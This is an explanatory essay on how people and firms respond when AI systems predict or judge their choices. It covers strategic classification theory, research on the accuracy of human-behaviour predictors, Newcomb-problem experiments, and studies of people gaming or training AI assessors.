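# How people and firms respond when AI systems can predict their choices

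## What changes when a choice can be predicted

Banks, insurers, online shops and media platforms use statistical models to predict whether a person or firm will, for example, repay a loan, file a claim, accept a price or watch a video to the end. They then act on the prediction, usually by choosing what to offer and on what terms. The people and firms being predicted often know or suspect this, and some may respond by tidying up the records the model uses, changing how they actually behave, or hiding what they would be willing to pay. Many do nothing and accept the terms they are offered. Economists have worked on versions of this problem since at least the 1970s, and computer scientists began studying it seriously in the 2010s, as machine learning spread into lending, hiring and advertising.

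A loan application involves most of the parts of a prediction. Suppose a woman applies online for $10,000. The lender collects recorded facts about her, such as income, card balances and missed payments, from the form, her credit file and perhaps her bank statements. Each fact that the model takes as input is a *feature*. The model uses the features to estimate the *outcome* the lender cares about, which here is whether she will repay. It estimates a 6 per cent risk of default. The *decision rule* covers the whole path from her features to the lender's answer. Here, the lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is between 5 and 8 per cent, at 14 per cent interest. The offer appears within seconds, before she can explain why she missed two payments in March. The model and the lender together are the *predictor*, because the forecast affects her only if the lender acts on it.

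She has more options if she thinks about the rule before she applies. Suppose that lowering her card balance by $2,000 would cut her rate to 11 per cent, saving her about $300 a year on a $10,000 debt, and that her sister could lend her the $2,000 for a month. If the saving matters more to her than the trouble of asking, then asking is her *best response*, the action that serves her best given the decision rule she believes she faces. Her belief matters as much as the rule, because if she wrongly thinks that lenders like to see a new store card, she will open one, and it may hurt her.

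### Who moves first

In the usual analysis, the lender moves first. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the steps. A person has true features that the lender has not seen. The lender commits to a rule and announces it. The person considers the rule and her own features, decides what to change, and submits the result. The lender then applies the announced rule, even if it now suspects that the money in her account is her sister's. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s described markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival does.

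This order of moves helps the applicant because she knows the rule exactly and the lender cannot change it after seeing what she did. Podimata concedes that applicants in practice are far from fully knowing the rule, and that no model of partial knowledge has become standard.

When the predictor moves last, the lender has already studied the borrower's record and sets a rate for her alone. Suppose she would accept anything up to 16 per cent and no rival will lend to her. Under the published rule she paid 14 per cent and kept the difference. A lender that has estimated her limit can offer 15.9 per cent, and her best response is to accept, because the loan is still worth more to her than no loan. Nothing she does at that point improves the terms. Even resolving to walk away at 15 per cent helps only if something in her record led the lender to expect it. Any influence she has over the rate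 comes from her earlier behaviour, but when she is building that record she has no rule to respond to and has to guess what someone will later infer from it.

A lender that uses a published rule makes some bad loans if its forecasts are rough. If it instead makes each customer an offer just under her limit, it loses her by overestimating that limit even slightly, so this strategy is profitable only if the lender can predict each customer individually.

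Real lending mixes the two orders. A bank may keep one rule for a year and then refit its model to how borrowers behaved under that rule. The bank's own decisions affect those data. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a bank that charges a high rate because its model predicts default, and the higher payments then cause the borrower to default.

The worry predates machine learning. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, an idea now known as Goodhart's law. For example, low credit card balances predict repayment as long as borrowers have no reason to adjust their balances to look good to the lender.

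The American economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976 about forecasting the effects of government policy. Relationships in past data reflect what people chose to do under past policy, and a new policy may change those relationships by leading people to plan differently. According to this argument, known as the Lucas critique, forecasters should therefore model what people want and what constrains them.

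### What a person can do, and what she has to know

| Response | In the loan case | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the feature (*gaming*) | Borrow from a sister to lower the card balance for a month | Which features count, in which direction, and roughly by how much |
| Alter the outcome (*improvement*) | Cut spending so that repayment really becomes likelier | What makes people repay, and whether the lender's data will show the change |
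| Withhold data | Refuse access to bank statements | How the lender treats a blank |
| Leave | Apply elsewhere, or go without | What others offer, and whether they use the same score |
| Act together | Join other borrowers in refusing or changing the same data | That enough others will do it too |
| Do nothing | Apply as she is | Nothing |

Gaming and improvement can look identical in the data. A lender who sees a lower card balance cannot tell from the balance alone whether the applicant cut her spending or got the money from her sister. Podimata distinguishes gaming from improvement by whether the feature a person changes affects the outcome or is only correlated with it. Studying harder for an entrance test improves a student's real prospects, while moving to a weaker school for a better class rank does not.

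Some people want to look like a bad risk. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital that gives extra follow-up care to patients a model flags as likely to be readmitted. A patient who knows this has reason to exaggerate her symptoms in the discharge interview.

Withholding data works badly when people with good records readily share theirs, because the lender will then treat a refusal as a bad sign. Collective action works only if many borrowers join in, because one borrower's data barely change a model that a bank has fitted to millions of records. Some people do nothing because they have worked out that no change is worthwhile, and others because they don't know a model is involved. Data on applicants who left their features unchanged don't show which reason applies.

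### How well AI predicts one person's choices

How much these changes matter depends on how accurate the predictions are, and predicting a group's average behaviour differs from predicting what one person will do. If 94 of every 100 similar borrowers repay, a lender that predicts repayment for all of them is right 94 per cent of the time but cannot tell which ones will default. The lender can accept this because gains and losses average out over a large loan book, but an applicant has only one loan. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the score from always predicting the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again.

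The best-known general predictor of human choices is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, further on 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur then assigned a probability to each of these participants' choices, given the instructions and everything the person had seen and chosen so far in that session. On average, it gave the choice actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialist models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. These averages are geometric means, converted from the log-likelihoods that the researchers report. Centaur beat the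 specialist models in all but one experiment, and also beat them when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option to a gambling task that had only two in the training data.

Critics doubted that Centaur's predictions relied on the content of the tasks at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Its predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialist models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of past choices, it beat them on two. People repeat and alternate their choices in regular ways, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without any information about what people are deciding.

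However, shortcuts cannot fully explain how these models predict choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on the same data, then removed what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and performed below chance. The question matters less to a lender or a shop, since a shortcut that predicts choices is good enough for them until circumstances change.

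These models are weakest when conditions change. Oh and Gobet found that, on familiar experiments, models with under a billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. All of them seemed to have reached the limit of what could be predicted. On eighteen new experiments, the models' performance varied widely, and only three of the fourteen beat the best language model without the extra training. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur did worse than a specialist model on a card-sorting test outside its training.

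Centaur predicts strangers' choices from what they have just done, while other research tries to simulate particular people from what they say about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since redone with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys. The model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Always choosing the most common answer scored 59.3 per cent. A simulation given only demographic facts scored 60.4 per cent, and one given the interview and the other survey answers scored 72.8 per cent. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 79.5 per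 cent of the time. The improvement from 59.3 to 72.8 per cent is about two thirds of the difference between always choosing the most common answer and matching participants' own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a much poorer result. They built "digital twins" of real people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answering scores 0.629. Twins built only from demographic facts scored 0.746, and chance could explain the difference. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows how well the twins predict who will answer higher or lower than others, averaged 0.20 with the full data and about 0.15 with demographics alone.

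The gap between the two results is probably due partly to the model and partly to the questions. General Social Survey items on politics, religion and family are close to what people talk about in a long interview about their lives, even after Park and colleagues removed the overlapping ones. Many of the outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, such as the intention to share a particular article, are less closely related to what people say in such an interview. A simulation can also look accurate by predicting answers near the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested guesses about personality, found low average error in many cases where the model had captured little about the individual.

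AI systems have a weak record of predicting choices about money, which are closer to what lenders and sellers want to know. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real payments, deciding, for instance, how much to share with or entrust to a stranger. Guessing the group's average choice for everybody was off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation with all the interview and survey data was off by 0.29, while people repeating the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choice that earns the most. *S²-MAS* (2026) reports a test on household financial choices in which the best of fourteen models was right 74.6 per cent of the time, only 2.8 points better than always naming the majority answer. That model was small and specialised, and on a subset of the same records it beat OpenAI's far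 larger GPT-6 Astra by more than five points.

Extra personal details do not reliably improve predictions either. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) added age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to transcripts of experiments and found practically no gain in predicting the individual. The transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices, which may have left little for a profile to add. The researchers also found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that this loss has grown in newer models.

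Specialised training can improve predictions of individual behaviour. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model trained on the records of about 288,000 people that outperforms general frontier models at this task by up to 28.4 per cent. This gain is relative, so its value depends on how well the general models performed.

Forecasting a crowd is easier than forecasting one person. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, started from a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels, receive what they ask for, and win a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. They wrote instructions for AI agents that reason different numbers of steps ahead, and chose the mixture of agents that best matched fewer than 200 human plays. Then they generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random,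 and recruited people to play them. The final data cover 4,249 people and 1,490 games. The agents gave the moves people made 1.54 times as much probability as the same language model without the special instructions, 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium of standard game theory, but only 1.22 times as much as a forecast that treats every move as equally likely. In games with roughly five to twenty options, a given person chose the agents' most likely move 24 per cent of the time and one of their three most likely moves 53 per cent of the time.

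Manning and Horton had about three players per game and used no information about any of them, so they forecast how play will be distributed across a population. A shop that sets one price for all its customers needs that kind of forecast. A lender that wants to offer our applicant 15.9 per cent needs information about her, and the most useful kind is probably what Centaur had, a record of the person's past choices in similar situations.

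## How people act when told that an AI is predicting or judging them

A lender that has accurately estimated our applicant's limit can charge her 15.9 per cent whether or not she knows that a model exists. She may also act differently because she believes a model can predict her choices, even if the model is poor or does not exist. Ordinary data on lending or hiring mix the effects of prediction and belief, since people who face a good predictor often know something about it. Experimenters can isolate the effect of belief by telling some people that an AI is predicting or judging them, telling others something else, and making sure the AI's actual skill does not affect the comparison.

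### A sure dollar and a box that may be empty

The simplest version of such an experiment uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had people play it for real money. Box A holds $1, and box B holds either $3 or nothing. A participant may take both boxes or only box B. Before she chooses, an AI predicts her choice. The experimenters put $3 in B if the AI predicts that she will take only B, and leave B empty if it predicts that she will take both. She does not know the prediction, and her choice cannot change what is in the box.

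| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both | $4 | $1 |

The causal argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place when the participant chooses. Taking both pays $4 instead of $3 if box B holds $3, and $1 instead of nothing if box B is empty. She gains a dollar either way, so the prediction gives her no reason to leave box A behind.

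The evidential argument treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Suppose the AI is right about 90 per cent of people, whichever way they choose. People who take only B average $2.70, while people who take both average $1.30, and she would rather be in the first group. Those who favour two boxes reply that the first group did well because of the AI's prediction, and that each of them would have received a dollar more by taking both.

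How accurate the AI must be for the evidential argument to favour taking only B depends on the sums in the boxes. If the AI is right with probability *p*, taking only B pays 3*p* on average and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so the argument favours taking only B only when *p* is above two thirds. In the classic version of the puzzle, the sure sum is $1,000 and the other box holds $1 million or nothing, so the predictor must be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

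Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues for taking both boxes against any predictor that could be built today, since it would have to rely on statistical patterns in people's histories. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, because he thinks it could work only by simulating people's thoughts. The person choosing could not then tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box.

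### Giving up the dollar

In their first study, Naito and Shirado told 100 people that an AI had predicted their choice and another 100 that a random picker wheel had determined what was in box B. In the AI group, 41 people took only B, compared with 26 in the wheel group. No AI was actually involved, and the program always "predicted" that people in the AI group would take only B. Each of those 41 people therefore received $3 but could have had $4 by taking both boxes.

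The difference was larger in the second study, which had 601 people. When a random generator filled the box, 15.3 per cent took only B, compared with 45 per cent when the instructions mentioned an "AI system". Another group first talked briefly with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about a recent expensive purchase and about luck and regret. The chatbot was instructed to end by hinting that it knew what the person would do next. In this group 42 per cent took only B, so the conversation did not add to the effect of mentioning AI.

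Across both studies, the odds of taking only B (the number who did so divided by the number who took both) were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. Naito and Shirado estimate the cost at between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent of earnings. The range is wide because people who take only B give up a dollar, which is a quarter of what both boxes pay if the AI predicted "only B" and all of it if the AI predicted "both".

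They also write that over 40 per cent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is probably too high, because between 15 and 26 per cent took only B even when a random device had filled it, a choice that neither the causal nor the evidential argument supports. Some of these people may have misread the task or liked a gamble, and the AI groups presumably contained similar people. The AI's effect is the difference between the groups, which is 15 percentage points in the first study and about 28 in the second.

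The reason the AI made a difference is less clear. After choosing, people in the AI groups of the second study guessed that the AI would match their choice about 62 times in 100, although they had no information about its accuracy. That is below the two-thirds threshold. At 62 per cent accuracy, B alone is worth $1.86 on average and both boxes $2.14, so the typical participant should have taken both boxes on either argument. Those who took only B also did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how they connected their choice to the prediction. A statistical model in which people mix causal and evidential reasoning described the choices best, but the evidence that the AI label increased evidential reasoning was inconclusive, with an 83 per cent probability that it did.

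Some participants gave reasons that fit neither argument. A few said they had tried to outwit the AI. They assumed it would predict that they would be cautious and take both boxes, so they took only B. But if the AI had made that prediction, it would have left B empty, and they would have earned nothing.

None of this makes it irrational to take only B. Someone who trusts the AI more than the average participant did, and who accepts the evidential argument, has a consistent reason to do so. Naito and Shirado also do not call the choice irrational. Naivety about technology does not seem to explain it either, since people who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to give up the dollar.

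### When the prediction comes from a phone company

The boxes are artificial, so in a third study 303 people read three everyday stories with the same structure. In one, a phone company has already decided who will get a discounted plan this year, choosing customers it predicts will use little data. A customer who doesn't yet know the decision can claim 5GB of free data today, or decline it to behave like a light user. Across the three stories, people gave up the sure benefit in 10.6 per cent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had. The effect is therefore not unique to AI, and people seem readier to credit a human expert with this kind of foresight.

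The stories are a weaker test than the boxes, partly because no money was at stake. Also, the phone company has settled eligibility only "for this year", so a customer who declines the free data may reasonably be thinking about the usage record that the company will study next time.

The fourth study repeated the box game for five rounds and showed people the result of each. For half of the 201 participants the AI always predicted "only B", and for the rest it always predicted "both". Choices in the first group stayed about the same. In the second, anyone who took only B found it empty, and many switched to taking both. By the last round, 69 per cent of this group were taking both boxes. The AI's predictions never changed, but its accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent.

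Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. People don't need to believe in the AI's powers for it to happen, because those who keep finding an empty box have an ordinary reason to take the dollar instead. The prediction came true because it also set the payoffs, as with the bank whose high interest rate brings about the default it forecast. The participants did not conclude that the AI was learning to predict them, and their average estimate of its accuracy stayed near 58 per cent throughout. An outsider could easily have drawn that conclusion from the accuracy figures alone.

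Almost a third of the second group still took only B in the final round, twice the share in the earlier study's random groups. Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that the AI's influence persists after repeated failure. However, no group played five rounds against a random device, so the comparison is with people in the earlier study, who chose only once.

### Turning down money to teach a machine

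Participants in the box game could not change the AI. Many real predictors learn from the people they predict, which gives those people a reason to consider how their choices will affect the next version of the model. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game to test whether people do this. In the game, one player proposes how to split $10. If the other accepts, both are paid accordingly. Otherwise, both get nothing. In a single round, a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

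Participants played 24 rounds as the responder, half with offers labelled as coming from an AI and half with offers from another person. Some learned beforehand that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than a control group did. A buyer might likewise refuse a high price so that a pricing model learns to offer lower ones. In a second experiment, another group learned that only strangers would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face it themselves, so the prospect of getting better offers later cannot be the whole explanation.

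Participants could insist on fairness at little cost, because they received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more to lose.

The team extended the work to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). People who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they came back for another session, even though they had been told their answers would no longer train anything. A firm that collects data this way would have trouble observing people's usual behaviour, even after it stopped using their answers for training.

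These participants may be giving up a few cents to improve a future proposer, or they may not be thinking about future consequences at all. Kool suggested the second explanation in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a university account of the research. The follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), separated the two explanations by reversing the AI's role. Now the AI would learn to respond to offers, and participants or others would make proposals to it in a later session. A participant who planned ahead would accept low offers, because she would get the money now and train an AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely on intuition when they train an AI, and the result is hard to explain by careful planning.

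People may also reject offers out of anger at an unfair proposer, and they seem to feel this anger toward machines too. In experiments with more than 6,000 people, participants paid to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans, according to the news report *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026). This fits Treiman and colleagues' finding that people accepted offers from AI and human partners at similar rates. But revenge alone would not explain why people who were told about the training rejected offers more often, since the control group saw the same range of offers.

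### Performing for an AI judge

Job applicants may change how they present themselves to match what they think an AI assessor favors. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found across twelve studies with 13,342 participants that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI is assessing them. They call this the AI assessment effect.

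In one of the studies, people were asked how they approach tasks in general, with no mention of assessment, which provides a rough baseline. They rated how analytical their approach was at 5.42 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Applicants therefore adjust their answers for human assessors too, but less than half as much as for an AI. This is gaming, since their thinking stays the same.

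The effect is small but appears in varied settings. In a field test on the freelancing platform Upwork, 278 applicants for an event-planning job rated themselves 4.41 on average with an AI assessor and 4.02 with a human one, although the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In another study, 1,789 people competed for places in a real research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 18 for someone with no overall leaning and to less for someone who puts them first. The median total was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an algorithm. The effect was smaller but still present when an AI screened the candidates and a human made the final decision.

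Small shifts can still change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer selected everyone who scored above 6 on the analytical scale, 27 per cent of participants would pass only under AI assessment. Some people would cross that threshold just by answering the same questions twice, so the effect of AI assessment is probably smaller than this figure suggests.

Participants presented themselves as more analytical to an AI because they thought it gives analytical qualities more weight than a human assessor does. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) also reports two separate studies in which people consistently saw AI as driven by reason and humans as driven by emotion. Goergen and colleagues tested whether this belief causes the change in behaviour by asking some participants assessed by an algorithm to write down why their expectations about it might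 be wrong. That group ranked the analytical attributes about as people did for a human assessor. In a further experiment, participants who were asked for a reason why the algorithm assessing them might be able to focus on emotion and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than those facing a human.

The same guesswork affects how people do paid work. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) hired 208 people online to write captions for 20 pictures each. They told about half that a graduate student would judge the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would, and paid $1 for each caption in the top 30 per cent. Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on them. They also pasted text into 20.1 per cent of their captions, against 10.4 per cent, which suggests they more often used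 a chatbot or another tool.

ChatGPT and the human graders disagreed about whether the captions written for ChatGPT were worse. Both scored every caption out of 9, regardless of which judge the worker had expected. ChatGPT gave the captions written for it lower marks than the others, 6.05 against 6.32, while the human graders slightly preferred them, by 5.07 to 4.97. Only after adjusting for length were both judges' scores lower for the captions written for ChatGPT, by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation. The adjustment is open to question, because telling people that ChatGPT would judge them made them write longer captions, and an employer who wants detailed captions would welcome the extra length.

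The workers may also have misjudged how they would be graded. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the human graders and half a point more from ChatGPT, yet the people writing for a human wrote less. Almog and colleagues suspect that they expected a human to prefer concise writing. If so, they held back on what human graders rewarded most. Alternatively, they may have cared more about a person's good opinion, since they reported being happier about a high score than the ChatGPT group did.

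Firms have a reason to switch to AI assessment anyway, because it is much cheaper. Grading all the captions cost Almog and colleagues $11.67 with ChatGPT, plus a day of programming, and $6,480 with three graduate students. As more employers switch, more applicants will learn that an AI is assessing them, under disclosure rules such as New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's AI Act. An applicant who learns only that much has to guess what the AI rewards, and she will act on her guess. If she wrongly assumes that it gives no credit for intuition, she will hide a quality that the employer may have been looking for.

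## Gaming a score: the theory of strategic classification

The job applicants and caption writers in the last section had to guess what an AI judge rewards. The theory of strategic classification starts by assuming instead that people know the decision rule exactly and find the easiest way to satisfy it. Its standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with the example of school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could consider the number of books at home when deciding whom to admit. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

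### The model and a worked example

The decision-maker publishes a classifier *f*, a decision rule with only two answers, +1 for accept and −1 for reject. A person with true features *x* may present different features *x′*. She chooses

Δ(*x*) = the *x′* that maximises *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*).

Here *f*(*x′*) is the answer she gets for the features she presents, *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost to her of changing *x* into *x′*, and Δ(*x*) is her best response. Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is a gain of 2, so she changes her features only if she can get accepted at a cost below 2. In a tie, she leaves them as they are. The decision-maker wants *f*(Δ(*x*)) to equal *h*(*x*), the correct answer for her true features, for as many people as possible. Because *h* depends only on her original features, the model treats every change as gaming and never as real improvement.

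Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 600, and people whose true score is that high repay while the rest default. Applicants can raise their scores for $4 a point, which does nothing for their ability to repay. Approval is worth $200 to each of them, so nobody will buy more than 50 points. An applicant with a true score of 570 pays $120 to reach 600 and comes out $80 ahead. An applicant at 540 would have to pay $240, so he doesn't try. Everyone between 550 and 600 games the score, and the lender makes bad loans to all of them.

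The lender can prevent this by raising the threshold to 650. The man at 570 now needs $320 worth of points and gives up, while a woman at 620 pays $120 and gets her loan. The lender again approves the people with true scores of 600 or more, as it would have done if gaming were impossible. (Strictly, the threshold has to be a hair under 650, since someone at exactly 600 gains nothing by paying $200.)

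Hardt and colleagues proved that this remedy works for many features at once if costs are *separable*, meaning that *c*(*x*, *x′*) = max{0, *c*₂(*x′*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. Here *c*₂(*x′*) is the cost of the features she wants to present, and *c*₁(*x*) is a credit for those she already has. For example, a family going from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. The decision-maker can then rank people by how much their features cost to acquire, and use past cases to find a cut-off close to the best possible. With arbitrary costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to find one in reasonable time when there are many possible sets of features.

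### Who pays for the higher threshold

Raising the threshold protects the lender but costs good borrowers money. If nobody gamed the system, a woman with a true score of 610 would qualify for a loan without paying to raise her score. With the threshold at 650, she has to pay $160 to reach it, which makes her no more likely to repay.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of these costs the *social burden*. In symbols, it is

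*B*(*f*) = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x′*) over all *x′* with *f*(*x′*) = 1 | *y* = 1 ],

where *y* = 1 marks the people who deserve acceptance and E is the average over them. Suppose the true scores of good borrowers are spread evenly from 600 to 800. With the threshold at 650, a quarter of them fall short, by an amount that costs $100 on average to make up. The social burden is therefore $25 per good borrower, compared with nothing at 600.

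Milli and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions on costs, any rule that makes the lender more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming also raises the social burden. But the lender doesn't have to raise the cutoff all the way to 650. At 625, only people with true scores between 575 and 600 get loans they shouldn't have, which is half the original range, and the social burden is $6.25, a quarter of what it is at 650. Raising the cutoff by the first few points adds little to the burden because few good borrowers fall short and each needs only a few points.

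Milli and colleagues think most institutions should choose a rule somewhere between strict and lax. They give the example of an aid agency that uses a model to decide where to send help after a disaster. A strict rule would put a heavy burden on the people in greatest need, and a lax one would let others take supplies meant for them.

### Two groups and one threshold

The remedy restores the right approvals only because everyone in the example pays the same $4 a point. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines what happens when one group pays more. Suppose group A still pays $4 a point but group B pays $8, so people in B can afford at most 25 points. A true score of 600 still separates good borrowers from bad ones in both groups, and the lender must use one threshold for everyone, as anti-discrimination law often requires.

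| Published threshold | Lowest true score approved in group A | Lowest true score approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 575 | 600 |
| 640 | 590 | 615 |
| 650 | 600 | 625 |

No single threshold classifies both groups correctly. At 640 the lender approves people in A who will default and rejects people in B who would repay. A threshold below 625 or above 650 only adds mistakes. Hu and colleagues proved that, in general, a lender with the best possible threshold makes all its wrongful approvals in the group with low costs and all its wrongful rejections in the group with high costs. Costs can differ even when both groups face the same prices, because costs in this model include how heavily an expense weighs on a person, and $100 is a larger sacrifice for someone with little money.

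Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidising group B, though a natural response, leaves both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the lender minds rejecting a good borrower more than approving a bad one, so it sets the threshold at 625. It then pays part of B's costs, bringing them down to $5 a point. People in B can now afford 40 points, so the lender can raise the threshold to 640 without losing any good borrowers. A woman in B with a true score of 620 used to pay $40 for 5 points and now pays $100 for 20. In group A, people with true scores between 590 and 625 pay $60 more than before, and those between 575 and 590 lose their loans. The lender gains if the subsidy costs less than the bad loans it avoids.

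Groups can also differ in their scores before anyone games them. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher threshold therefore places a larger burden on Black borrowers who repay than on their white counterparts, even if raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. Milli and colleagues used real scores but assumed the cost of raising them, so the size of the gap in dollars is unknown.

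### Whether people compute a best response

If everyone best-responded to a threshold of 600, everyone between 550 and 600 would raise their score to exactly 600, leaving none just below. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that real scores seldom look like this. In American data from 2003, when lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their prime rates, the distribution of scores runs smoothly through 620. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners just short of a rounding point a reason to post fake reviews, but ratings do not bunch at the rounding points either.

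The credit data alone would be weak evidence, because lenders used different cut-offs and looked at other features too. A third case suggests that the model holds when people know the cut-off and can control the score precisely. In New York's high school exit exams, the number of papers at each score used to jump at the pass mark because teachers, who knew the mark and did the grading, raised papers that fell just short. The jump disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. Students still wanted to pass just as much, but they could not control their scores precisely. Even people who know the rule can miss their target, and participants in a field experiment with a lending app in Kenya both overshot and undershot.

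This means 650 may be the wrong threshold for the lender if some borrowers never change their features. Those with scores between 600 and 650 would repay, but the lender rejects them to guard against gaming by others. If it refits its rule to the data, it sees good borrowers just below the line and lowers the threshold to 600. People with scores between 550 and 600 then game their way in, their loans go bad, and the lender raises the threshold again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, in a simple one-score version of the model, this cycle never settles if any fraction of people, however small, never change their features while the rest best-respond. In their model, the lender learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but a real lender usually doesn't, so it might stay at 650 without noticing its mistake.

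They also compared the standard model with a broad class of alternatives in which nobody spends more than approval is worth and a lower threshold never hurts anyone. A lender that assumes perfect best responses sets a threshold at least as high as under any of the alternatives, and so imposes the highest social burden. They proposed a model called *noisy response*, in which each person aims at the threshold plus a random error. Some people then overshoot and others fall short, so scores no longer pile up at the threshold, and there is a threshold at which the lender can stop adjusting. That threshold is lower than the one a lender would set under the standard model.

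### Unknown costs and copied tricks

The lender in the example also needs to know that a point costs $4. If the true price is $2, people can afford 100 points, and a threshold of 650 admits everyone from 550 up. If it is $8, the same threshold rejects good borrowers between 600 and 625. Podimata notes that researchers generally assume the decision-maker knows what acceptance is worth to people and what changes cost them, and lacks only their original features. Small errors in these assumptions may be tolerable. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where the cost to a spammer is the revenue lost by changing a review, for example by removing a link. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when their cost estimates were only roughly right and the amount of gaming differed from what they had assumed.

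The standard model also assumes that each person works out her response alone, but in practice people share tips. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models this kind of learning with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread when they do better than average and nobody computes a best response. In the model, good borrowers can apply as they are or make an effort to look better. Bad borrowers can fake their data with little effort or make a greater effort to improve. Moderate lenders accept good borrowers but also accept bad ones who fake their data, while strict lenders accept only good borrowers who have made the effort to look better.

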